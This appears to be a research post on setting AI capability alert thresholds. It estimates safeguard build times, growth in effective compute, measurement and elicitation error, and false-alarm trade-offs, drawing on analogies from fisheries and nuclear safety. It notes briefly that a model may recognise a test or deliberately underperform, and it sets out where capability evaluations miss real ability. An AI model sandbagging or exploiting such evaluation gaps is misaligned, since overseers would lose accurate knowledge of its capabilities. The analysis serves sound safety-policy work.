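The critical path for the deployment safeguards is threat modelling, classifiers, red-teaming and the final tests. It takes 1 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5 months in the fast case and 2 + 4 + 3 + 1 = 10 months in the slow one. Monitoring and account enforcement together take 1.5 to 3 months, so they finish before the classifiers, and speeding them up would save no time. In the fast case, cutting the classifier work from two months to one would save only half a month, because red-teaming would then have to wait for account enforcement.

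The result is longer than any of the intervals between the public dates, as expected if the companies had begun work before those dates. A developer that kept its safeguards up to date between alerts would need less time, and one that had to invent a new kind of safeguard would need more.

Security has an earlier deadline. If training ends three months before the planned release, which is another assumption, the developer has to start on security 6 to 18 months before training ends, or 9 to 21 months before release, so security determines how early the alert has to come. A developer that already has the necessary security needs the alert only 4.5 to 10 months before release.

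Without an alert, the developer might start on the deployment safeguards only when training ended. The safeguards would then be ready 4.5 to 10 months later, which is 1.5 to 7 months after the planned release date. Even the shortest delay would be about the six weeks that Amodei considered very substantial.

The roughly 14 months between Google DeepMind's first CBRN alert and Argon would have been enough time to build the deployment safeguards in both the fast and slow cases, but enough for security only in the fast case. The two months after the CBRN alert on Gemini 3.7 Flash would not have been enough for either, even in the fast case. If level 5 security takes two to three years, as Nevo's proposal implies, the developer has to start building it 27 to 39 months before release.

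## How far below the danger level an alert must sit

An alert gives a developer as much time as its models take to get from the alert threshold to the danger level. Google DeepMind originally set this gap at a sixfold rise in effective compute, which matched its testing schedule but not the time needed to build safeguards. To base the gap on that time instead, a developer has to estimate how fast its models are improving and how long it will take to react.

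### The distance formula

The calculation uses these quantities, with all times in years:

- B, the buffer: the effective compute at the critical capability level (CCL) divided by the effective compute at the alert threshold
- g, the factor by which the effective compute of the developer's best model grows each year
- I, the interval between rounds of tests
- a, the time needed to assess an alert and agree on a plan
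- b, the time needed to build the safeguards
- w, the part of the build time that earlier work has already saved
- T, the total reaction time, which is I + a + b − w

In the worst case, the developer tests a model just before it reaches the alert threshold. The next test comes a full interval later, the assessment follows, and then the remaining building work. By the time the safeguards are ready, T years have passed and effective compute has grown by a factor of g^T. The best model will still be at or below the CCL only if

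B ≥ g^T

The same formula shows how long an existing buffer lasts: log B divided by log g, in years.

This assumes that growth is smooth and g stays constant, that the CCL corresponds to a fixed amount of effective compute, that the tests are accurate, and that the developer knows its build time. Work done in advance counts toward w only if it shortens the critical path.

If better algorithms alone raise effective compute sixfold a year, g is 6 and a sixfold buffer lasts 12 months. If the computing power used in training also grows fourfold a year, g is 6 × 4 = 24, and the buffer lasts log 6 / log 24 = 0.56 years, or 6.8 months. A three-month test interval and one month of assessment then leave 2.8 months to build deployment safeguards, less than the 4.5 to 10 months estimated earlier. At that rate, a developer that needs a year to react would need a 24-fold buffer.

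At g = 24, effective compute grows by about 30 percent a month, so each month the developer cuts from T shrinks the required buffer by almost a quarter. Testing monthly instead of quarterly cuts two months from T and shrinks the buffer by about 40 percent. Testing more often probably costs much less than building safeguards two months faster.

### How fast effective compute is growing

The sixfold figure for algorithms comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which derives it by combining the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. This scale is the overall score that Google DeepMind's safety team worked on with Epoch AI. The figure for algorithms is unrelated to Google DeepMind's sixfold buffer.

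One study expressed a model's capability C as k log F + b, where F is its training compute, k is the capability gained per unit of log F, and b rises as algorithms improve. The study estimated k from three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

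The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1 to 50, mainly because the Llama families give different values of k. Llama 3.1 alone implies about 20-fold progress a year, a result Ho and colleagues were suspicious of. When they looked only at the models with the most efficient algorithms, the central estimate rose to 9.

Other estimates are further apart. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older estimate of about 3× per year for pretraining between 2012 and 2023, but estimates 16× to 60× per year for 2023 to 2025. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the higher result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Catch-up progress is also the wrong measure for setting an alert, because it tracks how little compute someone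 needs to repeat what a leading model already does, while a developer needs to know how soon its own best model will improve.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in training compute at fivefold a year since 2020. Using this figure raises g from 24 to 30 and shortens the time a sixfold buffer leaves to 6.3 months.

Recent disclosures from Anthropic make the split between compute and algorithms less certain. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) on 4 December. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used less than 10^26 operations in training, and he credited rapid algorithmic progress. The total includes reinforcement learning, according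 to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), though a commenter there noted that the largest models could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models.

Kaplan's account changes how much compute and algorithms each contribute to g, but it may leave the total unchanged. If the models improved at the observed rate while using less compute than outsiders assumed, algorithms must have contributed more.

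A developer can also estimate the total without splitting it, by converting capability growth back into compute. In the data that Ho and colleagues used, the best models gained 0.55 units a year, which gives a g of exp(0.55 / 0.168), or about 26. From April 2024 onward they gained 0.689 units a year, which gives about 60. This method relies on the compute figures for the Llama models but not on guesses about Claude or GPT. The faster rate seems to have lasted. Epoch AI describes growth in its regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as linear since September 2024, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't use extended reasoning.

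The next table applies three values of g to the earlier build times, with a three-month test interval, one month of assessment and no work done in advance. The times for weight security include the three months assumed between the end of training and release.

| Safeguards | T in months | Buffer at g = 6 | Buffer at g = 24 | Buffer at g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment, fast case | 8.5 | 3.6x | 9.5x | 18x |
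| Deployment, slow case | 14 | 8.1x | 41x | 119x |
| Weight security, fast case | 13 | 7.0x | 31x | 84x |
| Weight security, slow case | 25 | 42x | 750x | 5,100x |

The original sixfold buffer would cover only the fast deployment case, and only at the lowest growth rate. The slow security case would need an alert triggered by models from two years earlier. Those models might show no measurable sign of the dangerous skill, so a developer would do better to start the security work without waiting for an alert, which increases w.

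Actual test intervals have also been longer than three months. Google DeepMind's last two full CBRN assessments before Gemini 4 were 25 weeks apart. With that interval, the fast deployment case needs about 11 months, which means a 20-fold buffer at g = 24.

### If progress speeds up

Progress may already have become faster than these figures suggest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up AI research inside the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found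 most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

Doubling the speed squares g. If g starts at 24, it becomes 576, and a sixfold buffer lasts 3.4 months. That is shorter than the test interval and the assessment combined, so the developer could use up the buffer before agreeing on a plan.

nostalgebraist, in the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offered a less alarming explanation. The overall frontier sped up in 2024 because OpenAI's models did, after the company began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Each company may therefore have sped up once, for the same reason, at different times. If so, it would be a mistake to add a second doubling to the rate of 60, which already includes the first.

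The buffer an alert needs depends on which explanation is right. If the cause was a one-time change in method, g settles at a new constant value, and the developer can recalculate the buffer once. If AI is speeding up its own development, g keeps rising while the developer builds the safeguards. Suppose g starts at 24 and the speed of progress doubles steadily over the following year. The average speed is then 1.5 times the starting speed, so a one-year reaction time needs a buffer of 24^1.5, or about 118, instead of 24.

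A developer would notice such a change only after a delay. In tests on simulated data, Ho and colleagues found that their index could detect a doubling in speed within two to three months under realistic conditions, but it also raised false alarms in 38 percent of simulations with no acceleration. They recommend using it alongside other evidence, as a prompt for further investigation. If progress doubled in speed and a developer took three months to detect it, those three months would use up six months of a 12-month buffer.

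### When one model crosses the whole buffer

The formula treats progress as smooth, but a developer's best model improves in steps, each time a new one arrives. If one step is larger than the buffer, the developer can go from a model below the alert to a model above the CCL without warning.

The release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 could have crossed a sixfold buffer in one step. A comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's measurements on AECI, the company's internal version of Epoch's index. Anthropic's models had been gaining 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead of schedule. It also came about two months after the previous leading model, so the step was worth about seven months of ordinary progress. The original post put it at more than eight. A sixfold buffer lasts 6.8 months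 at g = 24 and 5.3 months at g = 60.

Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later and was less capable than Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above the old trend, within the margin of error. A developer that tested only its Opus models would have concluded that nothing unusual had happened, so the tests need to include the developer's most capable model, even if it doesn't plan to release that model generally.

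To allow for steps, the developer can express the largest step it expects in months of ordinary progress and, if that is longer than the test interval, use it in T instead. With a seven-month step, one month of assessment and 4.5 months of building, T is 12.5 months. At g = 24, the buffer then has to be about 27-fold, nearly three times the 9.5-fold buffer for smooth growth. This is a minimum, because the next model after the alert could also be an unusually large step.

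Long periods of slow progress can precede such steps. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed its problems around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This is an outsider's reconstruction, based partly on an OpenAI executive's description of the model. If it is right, a developer that estimated g during the slow period would have set its buffer far too small.

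Testing partly trained versions of a model can divide a large step in capability into smaller ones. If the developer tests a model a third and two thirds of the way through training, the alert can go off before the final weights exist. The extra notice is at most the remaining training time, typically weeks or a few months. That may be enough to delay a release or restrict access, but not to build a new level of security.

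### Progress that effective compute does not capture

Developers calculate effective compute from scaling laws, which predict how well a model will perform from its size, data, algorithms and training compute. The usual measure of performance is pretraining loss, or how badly the raw model predicts text it hasn't seen. Kaplan points out that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant.

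That later stage can account for a lot of progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, picked out GPT-4o and o3, both OpenAI models, from the figures the two companies published. The models had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 13.6 points a year, that 22-point difference equals more than a year and a half of progress, and an alert based on loss would have missed almost all of it.

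Anthropic's models followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. According to Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Test setups varied between models, so small differences mean little, but a gap of 22 points is hard to attribute to the setup.

Loss can also exaggerate progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, but capability indexes showed no matching acceleration. If OpenAI had set a buffer equal to one year's fall in loss at the old rate, its models would have crossed it in under two months.

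Caputo (2025) warned of the first problem early that year in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, arguing that governments were basing their rules on the scale of pretraining just as companies were turning to longer reasoning at the time of use. The 2026 figures have superseded the evidence he cited that pretraining might be "hitting a wall", but his point about the rules still applies because companies now improve models through both pretraining and longer reasoning.

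Google DeepMind partly anticipated this in version 1.0 by also planning to test after every three months of fine-tuning progress. But the gains from three months of fine-tuning can vary greatly from year to year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the growing length of tasks that AI can complete, argued that reinforcement learning had brought large gains while using only a fraction of total training compute.

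A developer can also increase a model's reasoning time after training, which leaves the weights, and therefore the effective compute, unchanged. A model that was below the alert with one minute to think might be above it with an hour. The developer needs to test with the longest reasoning time that users will get, or test again before raising the limit.

The amount of compute an algorithmic improvement is worth can also change with the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a new design improves efficiency by 1.1 times in a small training run and by 4 times in one that uses 100,000 times as much compute. A developer that measured the gain in small experiments would underestimate the effective compute of its next full-sized model by a factor of 3.6. That error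 would take up more than half of a sixfold buffer on a logarithmic scale.

### Can a dangerous skill appear suddenly?

The formula also assumes that models show some sign of a dangerous skill before they reach the CCL, which Shevlane and colleagues had warned might not happen.

Overall ability has been fairly predictable. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, leading models improved roughly in a straight line over several years, although the method does not assume any trend over time. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, their statistical model explained about 81 percent of the variation in scores on average. The scale also tracked a very different measure, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, based on how long a person would need. It explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of that length.

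Their forecast can now be partly tested. Extrapolating their trend to April 2026 gives a capability of about 3.0 units, which their formula converts into tasks of about 12 hours. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. The forecast was too low, but not wildly so for a model well above trend.

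Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled task length as a result of training compute and algorithms, with investment in compute also driving progress in algorithms. On that view, slower growth in compute would also slow the growth in task length, so every buffer would last longer. But the model excludes the case where AI improves its own software without more compute, which is when a developer would most need early warning.

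Forecasts have been less accurate when AI development methods changed. Ho and colleagues found that a straight-line forecast made in September 2024, a date they chose as a hard case, would have slightly underestimated overall ability the following year, probably because reasoning models arrived. Specific skills diverged more. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures jumped when reasoning models appeared and then improved two to three times as fast as before. The fourth, based on unusual machine learning problems with five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. A developer therefore can't assume that skill in biology or hacking grows at the same rate as the overall score.

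In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed loss as a shared measure of progress across companies. He is confident about the general trend and expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss, also called log-perplexity, falls to about 0.68 to 0.7. But he added, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), that he didn't know what those capabilities would be and that companies might not be testing for them. A buffer between the alert and the danger level doesn't help when a danger has no test and no CCL.

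Some apparent jumps in capability come from the tests. Ho and colleagues assume that a benchmark score follows an S-shaped curve as capability rises, staying near zero at first, then climbing quickly and levelling off near 100 percent. If capability rises at a steady rate, the score takes longer to go from 1 to 10 percent than from 10 to 50 percent. Someone watching only the score would see a long period of failure and then a sudden breakthrough. Tests that count only complete attacks, such as Google DeepMind's harder cyber challenges, exaggerate the effect.

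Better tests can prevent that kind of jump, but not a real break in the trend, such as a new training method that suddenly improves one dangerous skill. The evidence supports using trends to set a buffer for ordinary progress, with an extra margin for changes in method nobody has seen yet.

### Which unit to use

A developer can express the buffer in any of four units. The distances below correspond to one year of progress at recent rates.

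| Unit | One year of progress | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | About 24x to 60x | The developer can estimate it before testing | Misses most gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning |
| Benchmark score | About 14 points on Epoch's index | Includes gains from every source | Overall scores can hide changes in one dangerous skill |
| Task length | About 10x | Easy to relate to real work | Tests run out of long tasks |
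| Calendar time | 12 months | Matches the time needed to build safeguards | Nobody can measure it directly |

None of the first three measures has units that always represent the same gain in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no scale with such units, whereas one more degree Celsius always means the same increase in temperature. A rise in score from 50 to 73 percent and then to 88 percent may not be two equal gains in ability. He compares Epoch's index to IQ, where the size of each interval depends on the statistical model. He also warns that when two measures speed up together, as the index and task length did in 2024, they may share a flaw instead of confirming each other.

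Using loss as a shared standard is a problem because companies divide text differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic divides text into more pieces per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per piece. The same limit on loss would therefore be stricter for one company than for the other. This matters less for an alert inside one company, provided the company always measures loss on the same data in the same way.

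Task length is easier to understand, and *METR Time Horizons* put its growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. But the longest tasks are expensive to create and check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that the gap was widening, so a buffer that looked used up on benchmarks might still have some distance left in practice. A constant ratio would not affect the buffer, because it would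 shift the alert and the CCL by the same factor.

Calendar time is the only unit that a developer can compare directly with its build schedule, but it depends on a forecast of when a model will reach the CCL, which is based on measurements in the other units. A developer could sensibly set the distance in months, trigger the alert with tests of the dangerous skill itself, and use effective compute to decide when the next test is due. It would then recalculate the distance after every major model, and lower the threshold or build more of the safeguards in advance if the alert no longer gave enough notice.

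## Allowing for errors in the tests

The buffers calculated so far assume that a developer's tests show exactly how capable a model is. But a model can be several times closer to the danger level, in effective compute, than its results suggest. The alert then goes off late, and the developer loses lead time without knowing it. The developer therefore has to add a margin for error to the distance it needs for lead time.

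### Chance and small samples

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and a model answers 60 of them correctly. If the questions are a random sample of those the testers could have asked, the standard error of the score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. If the score also rises by 5 points each time effective compute doubles, one standard error is equivalent to one doubling. At 24-fold growth a year, a doubling takes about 2.6 months.

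Repeating the same test, as Google DeepMind does with its multiple-choice questions, doesn't help if the questions happen to be unusually easy or hard for the model. To halve the error that comes from the choice of questions, a developer needs four times as many questions.

Tests of dangerous skills often have far fewer than 100 tasks, because good tasks are expensive to build. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of Google DeepMind's 13 simulated cyberattacks. A model that can complete 20 percent of such challenges would fail all 13 about one time in 18, so the result does not rule out a fair amount of ability.

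The tested model may also differ from the released one. Google DeepMind ran its full CBRN tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. It didn't repeat them all on the final version because general benchmarks showed no material change and limited extra CBRN testing gave it no reason to. Skipping the repeat tests saves time, but a small gain in one dangerous skill could go unnoticed.

### Weak elicitation

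Chance can make a model look stronger or weaker than it is, but weak elicitation always makes it look weaker. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates how large this effect could be. The researchers examined published techniques for improving a finished model, such as giving it a web browser or prompting it to reason step by step. For each technique, they estimated how many times as much training compute a model would have needed to reach the same score without it, which they called the compute-equivalent gain.

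Toolformer, for example, was a small model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. The fine-tuning was therefore worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. Step-by-step reasoning was worth more than a 9-fold increase on many benchmarks, and most of the techniques were worth more than a 5-fold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training, so a person with a modest budget could find abilities that the testers had missed.

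These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' results instead of running their own experiments, and because a gain on one kind of task may not carry over to another. Training a model on human feedback improved its ability to follow instructions as much as using more than 3,900 times the compute would have, but it did not improve results on many other language benchmarks. Because of such gains, the paper proposed a safety buffer.

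Testers now routinely use most of these techniques. An alert threshold has to allow for the gap between what they achieve and what a capable attacker could achieve, including with methods discovered after the model's release. A developer can reduce this gap by retesting old models with new methods.

Gains made after pretraining can now be much larger. If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, the 22-point capability gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 corresponds to a roughly 170-fold increase in effective compute. OpenAI achieved that gain through large-scale training that few attackers could afford, so the usual gap between what testers and attackers can get from a model is probably much smaller.

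A model that recognises a test or deliberately underperforms can also look weaker than it is, and better tools or prompts may not reveal its full ability.

### From test scores to real harm

Even a precise, well-elicited score may be a poor guide to what a model would let an attacker do. Google DeepMind describes evaluations as "highly uncertain proxies for actual harm", especially when an attack requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing. This was the reason for the Panoplia Laboratories trial. Google DeepMind considered the trial's preliminary results when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro.

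Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the final results in February 2026, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Panoplia had by then renamed itself Active Site, according to *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a forum post about the trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, who attempted five tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Together, the tasks model how someone would make a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, but their only instruction was safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models.

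The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Four people with models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without them (6.6 percent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The models seem to have helped with parts of the work. In cell culture, 69 percent of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with models than without. When the researchers later pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62.

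| Measure | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Completion rate the researchers had planned for | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Succeeded at cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |

A developer that relied on the models' high scores on written biology benchmarks would probably have overestimated how much the models helped novices in a laboratory, so its alert would have come early.

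The trial is much weaker evidence that models are safe. So few people finished that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. Participants may also have used the models poorly. Forty percent of those with access never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. However, people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so extra use alone would not have solved the problem. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case.

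Some things were also easier in the laboratory than they would be for an attacker, because the organisers supplied the equipment and materials and participants did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. The trial could therefore have understated how much AI can help someone skilled at using it, and overstated how far a novice would get alone.

Trials like this are too slow to trigger an alert. The final results appeared about six months after the last session, and in that time effective compute would have grown almost fivefold at the 24-fold rate. But a trial can help a developer interpret its faster tests by showing how much practical uplift models with known benchmark scores provided. One trial provides only one such comparison, and it doesn't establish whether the benchmarks will overstate or understate the risk from the next generation of models. There is no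 good basis yet for converting this error into a fixed multiplier.

### Margins in other fields

Fisheries scientists have a formula for this problem. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on fishing, sets a limit for the amount of mature fish in a stock, below which the stock may reproduce poorly. Since the danger lies below the limit, the precautionary level is above it. Magnusson, in *Bpa from Blim*, gives the formula:

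precautionary level = limit × exp(1.645σ)

Here σ is the standard error of the logarithm of the estimated stock. A normally distributed error exceeds 1.645 standard errors in one direction only 5 percent of the time, so if the estimate is at or above the precautionary level, scientists can be at least 95 percent sure that the stock is above the limit. With σ = 0.2, the multiplier is 1.39, and a workshop report from ICES (2022) gives 1.4 as the usual figure. The simulations in another ICES (2022) report used a default σ of 0.212, which gives 1.42.

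That margin covers only measurement error. The first ICES report repeats a warning that if managers act at a level too close to the limit, a fish stock has little time to respond to changes in fishing. AI developers likewise need a margin that allows for measurement error and leaves time to build safeguards.

Fisheries scientists are sometimes very unsure where the limit is. For herring west of Scotland, estimates from different methods range from 46,600 to 430,770, a ninefold difference that far exceeds the 1.4-fold margin. AI developers have even less evidence. Many fish stocks have long records of catches and reproduction, but no Gemini model has definitely reached the CBRN or cyber CCL, so Google DeepMind cannot check how well its tests locate either level.

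Nuclear engineers explicitly allow for both error and time. *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, cites the rule that automatic protection must correct an abnormal situation before a reactor exceeds a safety limit. The trip setting, the reading at which protection starts, must therefore leave enough time for the protection to work. It must also allow for instrument error. For random errors, the guide endorses a standard under which engineers must be 95 percent confident that their error estimate covers 95 percent of cases.

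Small samples make that standard harder to meet. The NRC explained in an earlier draft, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), that engineers with few measurements need a wider margin because the measurements may not represent the instrument's usual behaviour. With only ten measurements, standard statistical tables give a multiplier of about 2.91 instead of 1.645.

The nuclear guide also separates random errors from biases. Suppose an instrument can drift by 0.25 percent every six months and goes 24 months between calibrations. If the drift always goes the same way, the total is 4 × 0.25 = 1 percent. If each period's drift is independent, engineers can take the square root of the sum of the four squares, which gives 0.5 percent. For an AI alert, the choice of test questions introduces random error, but weak elicitation introduces bias, which a developer has to allow for in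 full.

Engineers can check a sensor against a known pressure or temperature, but AI developers have no reference model with a known level of danger to check their tests against. And unlike a reactor trip, which stops or counteracts the dangerous process, an alert starts months of work while models keep improving.

US workplace rules use a simpler margin. For respirable silica dust, the exposure limit is 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air and the action level is 25. If workers' exposure is between the two, their employer has to keep measuring it, since one acceptable reading doesn't prove that every day is safe. The action level is often half the limit, but for lead it is 30 and the limit is 50. A factor of 2 can work for dust because exposure in a workplace usually varies around a fairly stable level. AI capability keeps rising, and at 24-fold growth a year it would cross a twofold buffer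 in 2.6 months.

### Adding the margin to the buffer

A developer can reverse the fisheries formula to place the alert below the danger level instead of above it, starting from the 24-fold buffer for a one-year reaction time. If the standard error in the estimate of a model's effective capability is a factor of 2, σ is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69, and the 95 percent margin is exp(1.645 × 0.69), or about 3.1.

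The developer also adds an allowance for elicitation. A fivefold gap, for example, would mean testers had missed one improvement at the low end of the range that Davidson and colleagues found for most techniques.

| Allowance | Multiplier | Total buffer | Months of progress at 24x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year to react | 24 | 24x | 12 |
| Measurement error | 3.1 | 75x | 16 |
| Elicitation gap | 5 | 375x | 22 |

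Possible errors in the tests account for almost half of the final distance. Both error figures are assumptions, and the total is sensitive to them. If the developer had estimated its measurement error from only ten past comparisons, applying the nuclear standard would raise the 3.1 to about 7.5 and the total to about 900-fold, or 26 months.

A developer can also make the buffer too large by counting the same error twice. Google DeepMind already allows for uncertainty when it decides whether it can rule out a CCL. If this allowance makes safeguards due at a measured level 3.1 times below the CCL, the alert has to be another 24 times lower, for the same total of 75. The buffer will also be too large if the developer multiplies separate margins for independent errors. If its growth forecast is also uncertain by a factor of 2, it should combine the two errors by the square-root rule, which gives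 a joint margin of about 5, whereas multiplying two margins of 3.1 would give almost 10.

The elicitation allowance carries a similar risk. Growth in effective compute, as measured by test scores, already includes improvements that the developer makes to its own methods over the coming year, so the extra factor of 5 should cover only what an attacker could already add today. The factor is needed because the CCLs concern real harm, and an attacker may elicit the model better than the testers did. If the developer instead defined the danger level by a score on the same under-elicited test, the factor would be unnecessary, because the bias would affect the alert threshold and the danger level equally.

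Slower progress reduces the buffer needed, but the error margin takes longer to cross. At sixfold growth a year, a one-year reaction time needs only a sixfold buffer. With the same allowances for error, the total is 94-fold, which takes about 30 months to cross. The allowances for error account for more than half of that time.

An alert that far below the CCL may be below models that people already use. Suppose Gemini 4 Argon was at a CCL when Google announced its restricted release in September 2026, and Google's models had improved at the 24-fold rate. An alert with a 375-fold buffer would have gone off in November 2024, more than eight months before the CBRN alert on Deep Think. If a developer introduced such an alert now and all its current models were above it, the alert could not provide 22 months of notice and would only show that work on safeguards should start immediately.

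Better tests would let the developer set the alert closer to the danger level. Closing the fivefold elicitation gap would bring it about six months closer. If sampling were the only source of measurement error, quadrupling the number of independent questions would reduce the measurement margin from 3.1 to 1.8 and bring the alert about two months closer. On these figures, a developer with a limited testing budget should improve its elicitation first.

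### False alarms and misses

The 95 percent margin in the fisheries formula reflects a judgment about which mistakes are worse. A developer that wants fewer missed warnings has to accept more false alarms.

A false alarm rarely wastes all the work that follows, because the developer will probably need much of it later. It does more harm if the developer switches safeguards on early, because the safeguards may block legitimate requests from scientists and security researchers. Anthropic accepted this risk with Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI reported that the model's stronger protections were a precaution against a danger the company could not clearly rule out.

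False alarms can also make staff less likely to act on real ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety guide *Design of Instrumentation and Control Systems for Nuclear Power Plants* warns that unnecessary trips can erode operators' confidence until they disregard valid signals. A long-standing alert, like the one Google DeepMind has had for cyber, could have a similar effect.

Suppose an alert threshold catches 95 percent of models approaching a dangerous capability level, but goes off so often that staff respond properly only 60 percent of the time. The developer then responds properly to 57 percent of those models. If a higher threshold catches only 85 percent but staff respond properly 90 percent of the time, the developer responds properly to about 77 percent. Lowering a threshold can therefore leave the developer unprepared for more dangerous models, even though the tests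 miss fewer of them.

If staff respond equally well to every alert, the best setting depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose a miss is R times as harmful as a false alarm, and p is the probability that the developer needs to start work now. If the harm of a false alarm counts as 1, the expected harm is p × R from waiting and 1 − p from starting. The developer should start when p × R is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is greater than 1 / (1 + R).

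At R = 19, the developer should start when the probability passes 5 percent. Using the fisheries formula's 95 percent margin therefore means treating a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The table applies other ratios to the same example, which assumes a one-year reaction time, a factor-of-2 measurement error and a fivefold elicitation gap.

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Start when the probability exceeds | Margin for measurement error | Total buffer | Months of progress |
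|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 1.0x | 120x | 18 |
| 4 times | 20% | 1.8x | 215x | 20 |
| 19 times | 5% | 3.1x | 375x | 22 |
| 99 times | 1% | 5.0x | 600x | 24 |
| 999 times | 0.1% | 8.5x | 1,020x | 26 |

Two developers could disagree a hundredfold about how bad a miss would be and still place their alerts surprisingly close together, only about four to six months apart. Their assumptions about elicitation could matter just as much. The bottom row is the least reliable, because it depends on how often very large errors occur, and no developer has enough past cases to know.

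The harm from acting unnecessarily also differs between kinds of work. Updating a threat model takes only a few specialists, so failing to do it when it is needed might be 99 times as bad as doing it unnecessarily. Blocking more biology questions affects paying customers, so the ratio there might be only 4. On those figures, a developer should update the threat model once there is a 1 percent chance that it needs updating, but block the questions only once the chance that blocking is needed reaches 20 percent.

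## Other ways to start safeguard work early

A developer can start work on safeguards early without an alert threshold. It can test its models at fixed intervals of progress, act on a forecast, apply safeguards whenever it can't rule out danger, or keep them on all the time. Anthropic and OpenAI have relied mainly on these methods.

### Fixed test intervals with a buffer

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required the company to test its models for dangerous capabilities every time effective compute grew fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements made after pretraining. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the original method also included a buffer, under which a model was supposed to set off the tests while the danger level was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away.

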